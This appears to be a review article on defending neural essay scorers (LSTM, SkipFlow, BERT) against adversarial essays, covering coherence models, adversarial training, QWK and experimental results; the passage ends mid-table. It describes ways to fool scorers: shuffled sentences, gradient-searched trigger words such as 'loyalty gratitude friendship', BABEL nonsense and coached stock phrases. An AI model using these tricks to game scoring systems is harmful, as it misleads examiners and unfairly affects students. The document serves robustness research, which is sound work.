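# Defending neural essay scorers against nonsense and gamed essays: coherence models, adversarial training and detectors

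## How neural essay scorers work and how essays fool them

Automated essay scoring uses computers to mark written answers. Testing companies and school systems use it because human marking is slow and expensive. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) reports roughly fifteen million test takers in three years. Human raters used to check every machine mark. By 2021 some school systems, including Ohio's, had dropped the check, according to *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021). The marks influence decisions about college places, jobs and visas.

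An essay scorer is a program that predicts the mark a human rater would give. This is a narrower task than judging an essay, and the scorer can give a wrong mark to a text unlike those it learned from, such as a good essay with its sentences in random order or grammatical prose that means nothing. Researchers call a text adversarial when someone has designed it to get a wrong mark from a scorer.

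### Learning from human marks

The idea goes back to Ellis Page in the 1960s. Page separated the quality a rater cares about, such as apt word choice, from something a computer can count, such as the share of uncommon words, and hoped that the count would track the quality. Les Perelman, a writing researcher at MIT and the best-known critic of machine marking, argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that the field has hardly changed since. He compares the method to judging how well read people are by their bookshelves, which is usually a fair guess, except that anyone can buy books by the foot. The most studied scorer of this type is e-rater, from Educational Testing Service (ETS), which makes the GRE test for graduate school. It computes about a dozen features, including grammar errors, word length and organization, and combines them by linear regression.

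A neural scorer dispenses with the list of features and learns its own from the text. Taghipour and Ng (2016), in *A Neural Approach to Automated Essay Scoring*, built the one that later work on defenses most often starts from. Each word enters as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes how the word is used. A recurrent network called an LSTM (long short-term memory) goes through the words in order and updates an internal state at each one. The scorer then averages all those states and converts the average into a single number between 0 and 1:

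h_t = LSTM(h_{t−1}, x_t)

m = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n) / n

ŷ = sigmoid(w · m + b)

Here x_t is the vector for the t-th word, h_t is the state after that word, n is the number of words, and w and b are weights that the network learns. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers put the human marks on the same scale, so an 8 on a question marked from 2 to 12 becomes 0.6. Training then repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the gap between prediction and mark. Finally, the developers convert the predictions back to the original range.

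The average of the states does not depend on their order, so word order can affect the mark only by changing individual states. If a state mostly reflects the last dozen words or so, moving a whole sentence changes the states near the joins and leaves the rest roughly as they were.

The training objective also doesn't explicitly reward coherence, even in more complex designs. A scorer learns to use coherence only if that improves its predictions, and on honest essays it may add little, because students who order their sentences well also tend to have better vocabulary and write longer essays. Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe (2018), in *Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input*, note that overall marks for writing correlate highly with coherence. A scorer that ignores sentence order can therefore do well, as long as it isn't given essays that are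 incoherent but otherwise strong.

Later designs tried to improve on averaging. SkipFlow compares the LSTM's states at several points in the essay to try to capture the text's coherence. A memory network, usually abbreviated MANN, stores sample essays for each mark and compares new essays with them. Transformers came next. They compute the representation of each word from all the other words in the passage at once and also encode each word's position. BERT, the most common transformer in essay scoring, is pretrained on a large body of general text. Developers add a small output layer that produces a mark and usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on marked essays. Singla and colleagues' BERT scorer pools the outputs of the last layer, feeds them to a single output unit and is trained to minimise the mean squared error against the human marks. Fine-tuning BERT itself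 did not significantly change the scorer's accuracy.

Large language models can instead mark essays without being trained on marked ones. A developer puts the marking scheme and the essay in a prompt and asks for a mark. *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* (2025) tests a version of this in which the prompt also contains measured features of the essay. It uses a BERT scorer trained on human marks as the expected upper bound on performance. That expectation dates from February 2025, and large language models have changed a great deal since.

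### The ASAP essays and the agreement statistic

Nearly all of this research uses one collection of essays, from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 competition on the data-science site Kaggle. American students in grades 7 to 10 wrote the essays in response to eight questions, and human raters marked each essay twice. Papers usually give a total of 12,976 essays, although the counts for the eight questions add up to 12,978. The averages below come from Kabra and colleagues.

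| Question | Task | Essays | Mark range | Average words | Average sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argument | 1,783 | 2–12 | 420 | 23 |
| 2 | Argument | 1,800 | 1–6 | 430 | 20 |
| 3 | Response to a reading | 1,726 | 0–3 | 127 | 6 |
| 4 | Response to a reading | 1,772 | 0–3 | 109 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Response to a reading | 1,805 | 0–4 | 147 | 7 |
| 6 | Response to a reading | 1,800 | 0–4 | 180 | 8 |
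| 7 | Narrative | 1,569 | 0–30 | 205 | 12 |
| 8 | Narrative | 723 | 0–60 | 710 | 35 |

An answer to question 4 has only four or five sentences, while an answer to question 8 has thirty-five, so shuffling the sentences disrupts the shorter answer much less. Researchers normally train and test a scorer on each question separately and then average the results over the eight questions.

The standard measure of success is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which compares the disagreement between machine and human with the disagreement one would expect by chance:

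QWK = 1 − Σ w(i,j) O(i,j) / Σ w(i,j) E(i,j), with w(i,j) = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

O(i,j) is the number of essays to which the human gave i and the machine gave j. E(i,j) is the number expected in that cell if the machine assigned marks at random. N is the number of possible marks. The weight w grows with the square of the gap between the two marks, so a miss by three marks counts nine times as much as a miss by one. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

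Take ten essays on a question marked from 0 to 3:

| | Machine 0 | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Human 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Human 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Human 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Seven marks match and three miss by one, so the squared gaps add up to 3. The chance figure is the sum, over all sixteen cells, of the number of essays expected by chance times the squared gap. For example, the human gave two 0s and the machine gave five 2s, so 2 × 5 / 10 = 1 essay is expected in the cell where the human gives 0 and the machine gives 2, and that cell adds 1 × 2² = 4. The total is 17. The factor (N − 1)² cancels, so QWK is 1 − 3/17, or about 0.82. Published scorers do slightly worse on ASAP. Singla and colleagues give 0.764 for SkipFlow, 0.78 for the memory network and 0.74 for their BERT scorer.

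Suppose a test set has a thousand honest essays in the same proportions. Adding one page of gibberish that the human marks 0 and the machine marks 3, the largest possible error, lowers QWK only from 0.824 to 0.819. In practice QWK would not drop at all, because ASAP is a collection of ordinary schoolwork and a test set drawn from it contains no deliberate gibberish. A high QWK is good evidence about essays like those in the test set, but no evidence about any other kind of text.

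QWK can mislead even on honest essays. *Automated Essay Scoring Using Transformer Models* (2021) lists 0.76 for the best model of Taghipour and Ng and 0.96 for another recurrent network of the same year, on the same data. The second figure is probably higher because it pools all eight questions. A program that ignored the essay and returned the average mark for its question would get a QWK of 0 on each question separately, but a very high QWK on the pooled marks. This is because its marks would still differ between a question marked out of 3 and one marked out of 60.

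### Marks that do not fall

Farag and colleagues retrained Taghipour and Ng's scorer with no defense added, and it reached a respectable QWK of 0.739. They took highly marked ASAP essays, shuffled the sentences of each in ten different ways, and counted how often the scorer ranked the original above its own shuffled copy. It did so 43% of the time. When they compared each original with every shuffled essay in the test data, the figure was 47%. Both results are slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

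This failure, in which the mark hardly changes even when someone badly damages an essay, is usually called overstability. The opposite failure is oversensitivity, in which a tiny change to the essay changes the mark a great deal. The same scorer can have both problems. Singla and colleagues tested SkipFlow, the memory network and their BERT scorer for both, using 100 essays from each of the eight ASAP questions.

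They wanted to know which words the marks came from, and for this they used integrated gradients, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. It starts from an empty essay b and moves in small steps towards the real essay x, adding up along the way how strongly the mark F responds to each word:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

The words' shares add up to the mark, apart from a small numerical error, so each share can be read as that word's contribution. When Singla and colleagues shuffled the sentences, the shares changed by less than 0.002%. The marks differed by about 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for the memory network and 3% for BERT. Almost half of the essays whose marks changed received higher marks.

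SkipFlow was designed to model coherence, but when essays lose coherence, it raises their marks about as often as it lowers them. A scorer that responded to the loss would lower the marks, so SkipFlow's 10% shows that it is responding to something other than coherence.

Deleting words also had little effect. The BERT scorer kept 95% of its original QWK after the researchers removed a quarter of the words, starting with those that contributed least. SkipFlow gave one essay 25 out of 30, then gave it 26 after the researchers kept only 40% of its words and shuffled them. Singla and colleagues conclude that the scorers behave like "bag-of-words" models, which count words and ignore their order. This summarizes the experiments fairly, but it may be a little strong for the short reading responses, where the order of four sentences perhaps should not matter much. Singla and colleagues report one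 shuffling figure per scorer and don't break it down by question, so the effect on short responses is hard to separate from the effect on other essays.

They also asked two experienced raters whether the marks should have changed. Both raters said every time that shuffled and shortened essays should get lower marks. They saw the original beside the altered copy, which makes damage easier to spot than in ordinary marking. However, they often commented that they could not understand the altered text at all, which a reader would notice without the original.

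To test for oversensitivity, the researchers searched for trigger words. The search starts with a filler such as "the the the" and repeatedly replaces its words with those that, according to the scorer's gradients, will move the mark furthest in the desired direction. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" to answers to question 5 raised every SkipFlow mark, by an average of half the marking range. Three-word triggers raised SkipFlow's marks on all the essays for question 4 but on only 43% of those for question 8, which are by far the longest.

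### Older tricks: e-rater and BABEL

People were fooling automated essay scorers well before those scorers used neural networks. For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), ETS invited writing specialists, linguists and others to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did. Some of the most successful repeated the same paragraphs several times. Two human readers scored within a point of each other on 92% of the essays, while e-rater and the readers did so on 65%. The National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013), summarises the study as concluding that nobody should use e-rater without human scorers.

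In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates automated the trick with the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, which takes up to three keywords and fills grammatical templates with long, rare words. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) gave it "snow" and "holidays", and it produced sentences such as "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to ETS's practice service for the GRE, and 16 received the top mark of 6. Length helped, as 14 of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words. Perelman reached that length by interleaving the paragraphs of two generated essays.

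BABEL's designers built it to target scorers that reward rare words, so it may work less well on others. In the neural scorers that Singla and colleagues examined, rare words like "legerdemain" and "propinquity" lowered the score, while more common words like "celebration" raised it.

### How this differs from attacks on image classifiers

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from computer vision, where "adversarial" has a rather different meaning. In the classic image attack, someone alters a few pixels in a photograph of a bus and the classifier labels it an ostrich, although a person sees no difference between the two photographs. The classifier's error is changing its answer when the correct answer is still "bus".

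Unlike adversarial images, most adversarial essays contain changes that people readily notice but that leave the model's output the same. When Kabra and colleagues asked 200 people to mark altered essays, all of them noticed the alteration and marked the altered essay lower than the original, typically by three or four points out of ten. The scorer's mark should fall too. A standard defense for image classifiers makes their output steadier under small changes to the input. This would be the wrong fix for an overstable essay scorer, which already responds too little to damage that any reader can see. Trigger words are the closest case to the image attack, because a small change to the essay changes the score a lot. Even then, a human reader would notice three stray words, and the raters in Singla's study wanted to deduct a little for them.

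### Who attacks, and what they know

Test designers worry about the student in an exam room, who knows less than any other attacker. She first sees the question when the exam starts, cannot query the scorer, gets one attempt, and learns the result too late to use it. She can bring only what she has learned beforehand, such as rare words, stock phrases and the habit of writing long essays. Gaming means writing to raise the machine's mark without writing any better. Shuffling is not a plausible form of gaming, since a student who has written a good essay gains nothing by scrambling it. She also cannot run BABEL in the exam room, as Perelman admits.

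Coaching firms have more to work with, because they see the results of many students over many sittings and can buy marks from practice services such as the one Perelman used. They can't see inside the scorer, but they can find out by trial what raises marks and then teach it. In TOEFL Resources' *a few more e rater notes*, a test coach explains the method for the TOEFL test of English, which is to assume that almost any question allows an argument about health and have students memorise a topic sentence with a blank for the subject. ETS researchers whom Perelman quotes suggested that such memorised passages might be one reason why e-rater marked GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human raters did.

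A researcher with the model's weights can do the most. He can compute gradients, test thousands of variants in an afternoon and search for the exact words the scorer responds to, as Singla and colleagues did. No student will ever have that access, but once somebody has found a trigger, every test taker can use it, which is why Singla and colleagues call their triggers "cheat-codes". About 80% of the triggers also worked on questions other than the one they came from, though only within one type of scorer. A coaching firm without a copy of the real scorer would also need the triggers to transfer between scorers.

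Researchers have proposed three kinds of defense. In joint training, which Farag and colleagues introduced for neural scorers, the scorer is trained together with a second network that learns to recognise incoherence from shuffled essays. In adversarial training, developers add perturbed essays (real essays altered by rule) to the training data with the low marks they deserve. Kabra and colleagues describe *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (2019) as an attempt to improve a scorer with such examples, in this case permuted paragraphs and essays on the wrong question. The third defense, a detector, leaves the scorer unchanged and flags essays that a machine should not mark, so that a human can read them.

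## The case for training the scorer together with a coherence model

Since Taghipour and Ng's scorer largely ignores sentence order, Farag and colleagues add a second branch to its network that assesses only how neighbouring sentences fit together. The original branch still produces the mark. If it predicts a high mark while the coherence branch predicts a low one, the system flags the essay as adversarial and gives it zero.

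They want to protect neural scorers against only one kind of input, grammatical sentences in an incoherent sequence, and they say they are not looking for the best possible model of coherence. They also argue that retraining an existing scorer on shuffled essays is not enough, and neither is attaching a separately trained coherence model to it.

### From entity grids to sliding windows

Local coherence is how well neighbouring sentences connect. *Corruption Is Not All Bad* (Mim, Inoue and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "I saw Jill on the street. She was going home." If the second sentence were "She has two sisters", both sentences would still be grammatical and about Jill, but they would no longer connect.

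The best-known early attempt to measure this automatically is the entity grid, which Barzilay and Lapata (2008) introduced in *Modeling Local Coherence*. The grid has a row for each sentence and a column for each entity, meaning a person or thing that the text mentions in whatever words. A cell contains S if the entity is the subject of the sentence, O if it is the object, X if it has some other role, and a dash if it is absent. Here are four of the fifteen columns for their example, a six-sentence summary of the antitrust case against Microsoft:

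| Sentence | Microsoft | Trial | Evidence | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | O | X | – |
| 2 | O | – | – | X |
| 3 | S | – | O | – |
| 4 | S | – | – | – |
| 5 | – | – | – | – |
| 6 | S | X | – | – |

Coherent texts tend to stay with a few entities and put them in prominent positions, as this one does with Microsoft. Barzilay and Lapata measure this by counting transitions from one sentence to the next. The full grid has 15 columns with five transitions each, or 75 in total. Six of these go from S to a dash, so that transition has a probability of 6/75, or 0.08. A list of such probabilities represents the text, and a learning algorithm uses it to rank one ordering of the sentences above another. The bad orderings are random permutations of a real text, and researchers have tested coherence models this way ever since.

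The grid may capture little about sentence order in a short essay. Almost all of that information comes from entities that recur, because an entity that appears in only one sentence produces the same transitions wherever that sentence goes, except at the very beginning or end. Only three of the fifteen entities in the Microsoft example recur, and a student's answer of four or five sentences may contain hardly any that do. The grid also requires software that identifies grammatical roles and recognizes that "Microsoft" and "the company" refer to the same thing. Both tasks are harder when the writer makes many mistakes.

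In *A Model of Coherence Based on Distributed Sentence Representation*, Li and Hovy (2014) replaced the grid with a neural network that learns what connects sentences. The network converts each sentence into a vector and predicts the probability that a window of a few neighbouring sentences is coherent. They trained it on windows from real articles as coherent examples, and made incoherent examples by replacing the middle sentence of a window with another sentence from the same article. A document's score is the product of the probabilities for all its windows.

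They tested the network on reports about aircraft accidents and earthquakes, where it had to rank each original above random permutations of its sentences. The version that processes words in sequence was right 89.5% of the time on average, and the version that uses each sentence's grammatical structure was right 92% of the time. These were modest improvements on the entity grid, which scored 88.8%. The texts are also fairly easy, since they are about ten sentences long and usually have a clear structure.

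### The coherence branch

Farag and colleagues adapt the sliding window to student essays. Their coherence model works in four steps.

First, an LSTM goes through the words of each sentence separately. Its state after the last word becomes the sentence vector s_j, a list of 100 numbers. Second, the model joins the vectors of three consecutive sentences end to end and compresses the result into a vector c_j for the window:

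c_j = tanh(W · [s_j ; s_{j+1} ; s_{j+2}])

Third, it converts each window vector into a probability that the window is coherent:

p_j = sigmoid(V · c_j)

Finally, it averages these probabilities to get a coherence score C for the essay:

C = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_T) / T, with T = N − 2

W and V are learned weights, N is the number of sentences and T is the number of windows. A four-sentence answer has two windows, while a typical answer to ASAP question 8 has 35 sentences and 33 windows.

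When the researchers train this model by itself, each window has a label y_j, which is 1 if the sentences are in their original order and 0 if they come from a shuffled essay. Training minimises the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions:

L = −(1/T) Σ [y_j log p_j + (1 − y_j) log(1 − p_j)]

For a shuffled window, a prediction of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum, while a prediction of 0.1 adds about 0.1, so training heavily penalizes confident errors.

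The model differs from Li and Hovy's mainly in averaging the window scores instead of multiplying them. Farag and colleagues object that multiplication lets a single misjudged window ruin the score of a whole essay. Multiplication also penalises length. If every window gets 0.9, the product is 0.81 for a four-sentence answer but only 0.11 for an essay of twenty-three sentences, although the average is 0.9 for both. The results fit this explanation. The two methods did equally well at ranking each essay against its own shuffled copies, which have the same number of windows. When each essay was ranked against every shuffled essay in the test data, averaging raised the share of correct rankings from 62% to 69%.

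Averaging can also hide a break in coherence that affects only a few windows. If someone swaps the two halves of a twenty-three-sentence essay, only two of the twenty-one windows straddle the new join, and the other nineteen contain sentences in their original order. If those two fall from 0.9 to 0.1, the coherence score drops from 0.90 to 0.82. A random shuffle of all the sentences disrupts nearly every window, so this model recognises it much more easily than an essay with its paragraphs in the wrong order.

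### Labels for shuffled essays

In the joint system, the scorer and the coherence model have separate LSTMs but share the layer of word vectors at the bottom. Errors from both branches adjust the shared vectors during training. The training data contain the honest ASAP essays and shuffled copies of some of them, with a separate target for each branch:

| Essay | Target for the scorer | Target for the coherence branch |
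|---|---|---|
| Honest essay | Its human mark | Its human mark |
| Shuffled copy | The original's human mark | 0 |

Farag and colleagues train the scorer to give a shuffled essay the same mark as the original, for two reasons. First, if shuffled essays had a target of zero, the scorer would learn to predict zero too often. When they tried this, QWK on honest essays fell to 0.449. Second, keeping the original mark makes the scorer even less sensitive to order, so the network has to rely on the coherence branch to recognise shuffling. The labels therefore create the large disagreement between the branches that is needed to flag a shuffled essay.

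The coherence target for honest essays is less satisfying because ASAP has no coherence marks that cover all its questions. Farag and colleagues use the overall mark instead, on the grounds that overall quality and coherence correlate highly. This makes the coherence branch in the joint system a second essay scorer whose prediction should drop to zero for shuffled text, rather than a predictor of whether sentences are in order. An honest essay with excellent transitions and poor grammar has a low coherence target because its overall mark is low.

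Human coherence marks would be a better target where they exist. *ICLE++* (2026), which predicts overall marks from finer-grained traits, includes coherence on a four-point scale. Its description of a 4 mentions "sensible transitions", and that of a 1 mentions few or none. With marks like these, the coherence branch could learn how readers judge the connections between sentences, and the two branches could legitimately disagree about honest essays. Flagging tampered essays would then require another way to distinguish them from badly organised ones.

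### The flag

Let E be the mark that the scorer predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and C the coherence score. The system flags an essay if

E − C > θ

where the threshold θ is the average gap over M shuffled essays that the researchers set aside for this purpose:

θ = (1/M) Σ (E_i − C_i)

A flagged essay gets zero. Any other essay gets E, converted back to the original marking scale.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that two shuffled copies of strong essays have gaps of 0.75 and 0.55, so that θ is 0.65:

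| Essay | E | C | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, honest | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | Gets 0.85 |
| Strong, shuffled | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 | Flagged, gets 0 |
| Strong, shuffled differently | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 | Gets 0.80 |
| Middling, shuffled | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | Gets 0.55 |

The third essay goes undetected because its gap is below the threshold θ, which is the mean gap of the shuffled essays used to set it. Unless all those gaps are identical, some must be below θ, and if they are spread evenly around the mean, half will be. A lower threshold would catch more shuffled essays but would also flag more genuine essays.

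The fourth essay goes unflagged for a different reason. C can't be less than zero, so the gap can't be larger than E. With θ at 0.65, no essay with a predicted mark of 0.65 or below can be flagged, however incoherent it is. This may be acceptable if the worry is undeserved top marks, but a student who gets a middling mark for gibberish has still got more than she should. The published tests don't cover this case, because Farag and colleagues shuffled only highly marked essays.

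The threshold also allows no partial deductions. An essay whose gap is just below it keeps its full predicted mark, even though a human rater who found the essay hard to follow would normally take off a mark or two.

### What the experiments found

For questions 3 to 6, Farag and colleagues shuffled only essays with full marks. For the other four questions, the minimum scores were 10 out of 12, 5 out of 6, 23 out of 30 and 45 out of 60. They made ten shuffled copies of each of the 2,081 essays that qualified, 20,810 in total. They used four copies of each essay for training and all ten for testing. Training on all ten made marking worse and had a negligible effect on detection.

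They used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. The rankings below show how often a system ranked an original essay above its own shuffled copy, and how often above any shuffled essay in the test data.

| System | QWK on honest essays | Original above its own shuffle | Original above any shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scorer | 0.739 | 0.430 | 0.473 |
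| Entity grid alone | – | 0.718 | 0.706 |
| Coherence model alone | – | 0.946 | 0.689 |
| Scorer and coherence model, concatenated | 0.719 | 0.614 | 0.567 |
| Joint system without shared word vectors | 0.720 | 0.741 | 0.753 |
| Joint system | 0.724 | 0.770 | 0.777 |

The joint system ranks original essays above shuffled ones far more often than the plain scorer does. Its QWK is 0.015 lower, but the difference is not statistically significant. This is good evidence that a scorer can learn to penalise shuffling without getting noticeably worse at marking.

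Farag and colleagues argue against a simpler alternative to joint training, the concatenated system. To build it, they trained the scorer and the coherence model separately, joined the vectors each computes just before its final prediction, and used a standard regression method to predict a mark from the joined vector. On shuffled essays, this system does better than the plain scorer but much worse than the joint system.

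Most of this gain seems to come from the way the researchers label shuffled essays and from the rule that gives flagged essays zero, rather than from joint training. The version without shared word vectors keeps the labels and the flag, and it ranks 74.1% of originals above their own shuffles even though its two branches have no layer in common. That is 12.7 percentage points more than concatenation, while the full joint system gains 15.6. Sharing adds about three points on this measure and a little over two on the other, where the difference is statistically significant.

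Sharing vectors changes which honest essays get flagged. Without sharing, the system is biased towards flagging long essays, and the honest essays it flags average 426 words and 26 sentences. With sharing, they average 340 words and 19 sentences, closer to the shuffled essays' averages of 306 words and 18 sentences. Farag and colleagues suggest that the shared vectors benefit from more context, which would help most with long documents. Either version flags at most 1% of honest essays.

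The coherence model alone does much better than the joint system when an essay is compared with its own shuffled copies, but worse when essays are compared with shuffled essays in general. The joint system's flag may be part of the reason. The coherence model only has to score the original slightly higher than the shuffled version, whereas the joint system has to push the shuffled version past a fixed threshold. If it doesn't, the system makes no use of what the coherence branch has learned about that essay. A system that lowered the mark gradually as the gap grew might use this information better, but Farag and colleagues don't report testing one.

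### How many shuffled essays the flag catches

Farag and colleagues report rankings, not the share of shuffled essays that they flag. A rough figure can still be inferred. Let c be the share of shuffled copies that the system catches. A caught copy gets zero, so the original ranks above it. Now assume that the pairs in which the copy escapes rank as they would in the plain scorer, with the original on top 43% of the time. Then

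0.770 = c + 0.430 × (1 − c)

and c is 0.34/0.57, or about 60%. The same calculation with the rankings against all shuffled essays gives 58%.

The assumption could be wrong, because training teaches the scorer branch to give shuffled copies the same mark as their originals. Pairs whose shuffled copy escapes detection might therefore rank more or less at random. If the original ranked higher in half of those pairs, c would be 54%, rising to 77% if it ranked higher in none. The higher figure is effectively the maximum, because every caught copy counts as a correct ranking as long as the original keeps its mark. The calculation also assumes that the system almost never flags the originals, which fits the low rate of false flags on honest essays.

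By this estimate, about four in ten shuffled copies of excellent essays still get excellent marks. The same random procedure produced these copies and the training examples, so the test favours the defense. A catch rate of 60% is a big improvement on a scorer with no defense, but it is too low for a testing company to treat an unflagged essay as coherent.

### SkipFlow: a coherence design without incoherent examples

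SkipFlow attempts to get sensitivity to coherence from the network's design alone. Tay, Phan and colleagues (2017), in *SkipFlow*, argue that existing neural scorers do not model the logical flow of an essay over time. Their network compares the LSTM's state at one point in the essay with its state δ words later, then moves on δ words and repeats the comparison. For two states a and b, it calculates

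s(a, b) = sigmoid(u · tanh(aᵀMb + V[a ; b] + d))

where u, M, V and d are learned. M contains several matrices, each of which compares the two states in a different way. Tay and colleagues call the resulting numbers neural coherence features. The network joins them to the average of all the states and predicts a mark from the combination.

SkipFlow reached a QWK of 0.764 on ASAP, compared with 0.646 for an ordinary LSTM of the same size. Modelling coherence may explain the gain, but Tay and colleagues also offer another explanation. LSTMs have trouble retaining information over hundreds of words, and SkipFlow's comparisons give the output layer direct access to states from the middle of the essay. Changes unrelated to coherence also helped a lot. Stacking four LSTM layers raised QWK to 0.739, and letting the network learn which states to emphasise raised it to 0.737.

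The best values of δ also cast some doubt on the name. Sentences in the longer ASAP essays average about twenty words, so a δ of 20 comes closest to comparing neighbouring sentences. Tay and colleagues found that small widths did worse and that 50 to 100 words worked best, which means the network compares states roughly three to five sentences apart. They suggest that small widths may do badly because they require too many comparisons for the available parameters. That is plausible, but the best version of SkipFlow still does not compare adjacent sentences.

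The features may also partly measure length. Every essay is padded to the length of the longest one, so in a short essay the later comparisons involve only padding. The output layer could use this to estimate the essay's length, which is a good predictor of marks.

The training data matters more for defense. SkipFlow is trained only on honest essays and their overall marks. That data includes no strong essays put in a bad order, so the model isn't taught to treat an unusual pair of states as a fault. This may explain Singla and colleagues' finding that shuffling raised its marks about as often as it lowered them.

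This supports Farag and colleagues' view that a scorer needs explicit examples of incoherence. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those examples, because SkipFlow and the joint system differ in almost every other way too. A better test would be to train the joint system's coherence branch on honest essays only, or to train SkipFlow on shuffled essays with the same split labels. If SkipFlow then learned to give shuffled essays lower marks, the examples would matter more than the window design.

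### Coherence in later scorers

Kabra and colleagues observed in 2020 that very few papers from the previous five years had tested essay scorers on anything but agreement with human raters, and that those few mostly tested coherence. One of them, *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning*, describes a scorer that calculates one score for coherence and another for relevance to the question, then combines them with other features in a second stage. This is closer to concatenation than to joint training. The paper also tests two simpler scorers without this protection on a set that includes a shuffled copy of every ASAP essay, and they score just 0.119 and 0.128. It concludes that the coherence and relevance models make the full system more robust. Kabra and colleagues later tested this scorer and four others on a wider range of altered essays, and concluded that none of the five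 was robust.

Sharma and colleagues (2021) also aim for robustness in *Feature Enhanced Capsule Networks for Robust Automatic Essay Scoring*. They combine BERT's representation of the text with hand-made features and a capsule network, which groups its internal units into vectors. They report a QWK of 0.81 on ASAP, well above the joint system's 0.724, and say that their scorer identifies adversarial responses and gives them lower marks. If so, a scorer can be made robust without the small loss of accuracy seen in the joint system.

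Mim and colleagues use deliberately damaged essays to improve accuracy. They train a transformer designed for long documents to distinguish original essays from ones with corrupted words, sentences or paragraphs, and only then train it to predict marks. The paragraph-level changes address the weakness of three-sentence windows by teaching the network about the order of an essay's larger parts. The scorer set a new record for predicting organization marks, which reward essays that introduce a topic, take a position, support it and conclude. This result is for ordinary essays, and Mim and colleagues present the method as a way to score organization better, not as a defense. Still, it suggests that learning from damaged text need not make a scorer worse at its main job.

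Coherence models have also improved considerably since 2018, so a joint system built today could have a much stronger second branch. Farag's doctoral thesis, *Neural approaches to discourse coherence* (2020), describes a model that ranks original documents above shuffled ones 96.9% of the time. It learns to predict grammatical features of individual words alongside document coherence, which restores some of the information in the entity grid. *CoUDA* (2024) still averages over neighbouring sentences, but it uses pairs instead of threes and combines the average with a separate score for the whole text. Swapping an essay's halves barely affects the pairs, but the whole-text score could in principle respond to it. *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (2025) combines the entities that sentences share with the logical relations between them, such as cause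 or contrast. Its tests include TOEFL essays. All three primarily study coherence, so they don't show how well a scorer with one of these models attached would resist gaming.

The most recent scorers that deal with essay structure mostly aim at accuracy and better feedback. *The Order Matters* (Keramati and Warschauer, 2026) fine-tunes a language model with eight billion parameters to judge the parts of an essay, training on them in order from the opening to the conclusion. It compares this with training separate models or mixing the tasks at random, and concludes that a training sequence that follows an essay's structure can improve scoring and that a small model can compete with much larger ones. Neither finding measures how the mark changes when a student's sentences are out of order.

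*ArguLens* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that structure now helps with accuracy too. The system labels each part of an essay by its function, such as making a claim or giving evidence, and predicts the mark from these labels and measures of vocabulary and grammar. Adding human-assigned labels raised QWK by 0.055, to 0.813, on PERSUADE 2.0, a newer collection of student essays. This improvement is larger than the gap between most of the neural scorers on ASAP, so developers have a reason to model structure even if they don't care about adversarial essays. But such a scorer may not detect shuffling. A sentence that makes a claim usually still looks like a claim when moved, so a scorer that relied mainly on the number of claims and pieces of evidence would give the shuffled essay much the same mark.

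## The case for training on perturbed essays with low marks

Adversarial training is simpler than the joint system, which needs a second network, a threshold and a special rule for flagged essays. Developers spoil some essays, give them the marks they deserve, usually zero, and add them to the scorer's training data. The argument is that ordinary training data contain no essays made of well-written sentences in random order, so a scorer can't learn that such essays are bad. If it trains on enough of them with a mark of zero, it should learn to mark them down the same way it learned everything else. The method works with any damage that a program can produce, and the result is still an ordinary scorer, which can take off a few marks instead of all of them.

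Developers have to decide which essays to perturb, how to perturb them, how many perturbed copies to add, what mark to give them, and whether to reuse the same copies throughout training or keep making new ones. Researchers have made these choices very differently, which may be one reason they disagree about whether the method works.

### Zero labels in the joint network

The best-known warning against this approach comes from Farag and colleagues. When they gave shuffled essays a target of zero, the joint system's QWK on honest essays fell from 0.724 to 0.449. They attribute the fall partly to a bias towards predicting zero.

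The experiment measures how much accuracy the network loses when trained with zero labels, but not whether it becomes good at recognising shuffled essays. Farag and colleagues give no result for this version on shuffled essays because the flag relies on a gap between the two branches, and branches with the same targets make very similar predictions. However, they had already ranked originals against shuffled copies using the plain scorer, which has no flag, and they could have done the same here.

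Four shuffled copies of each of the 2,081 selected essays add 8,324 zero-scored essays, or 39% of the combined data. The share ranges from 15% for question 2 to 51% for question 1.

The choice of essays may have done even more harm than the number. Farag and colleagues shuffled only highly marked essays. Suppose that a scorer can tell how good an essay's sentences are but can't detect their order at all. Training to minimise squared error then pushes its prediction towards the average target of all the texts that look alike to it. On question 3, an essay with full marks appears once with a target of 1 and four times with a target of 0, for an average of 0.2. The table compares this with a training set that contains one shuffled copy of every essay:

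| Human mark (out of 3) | Target for the honest essay | Best prediction, full-mark essays shuffled four times | Best prediction, every essay shuffled once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
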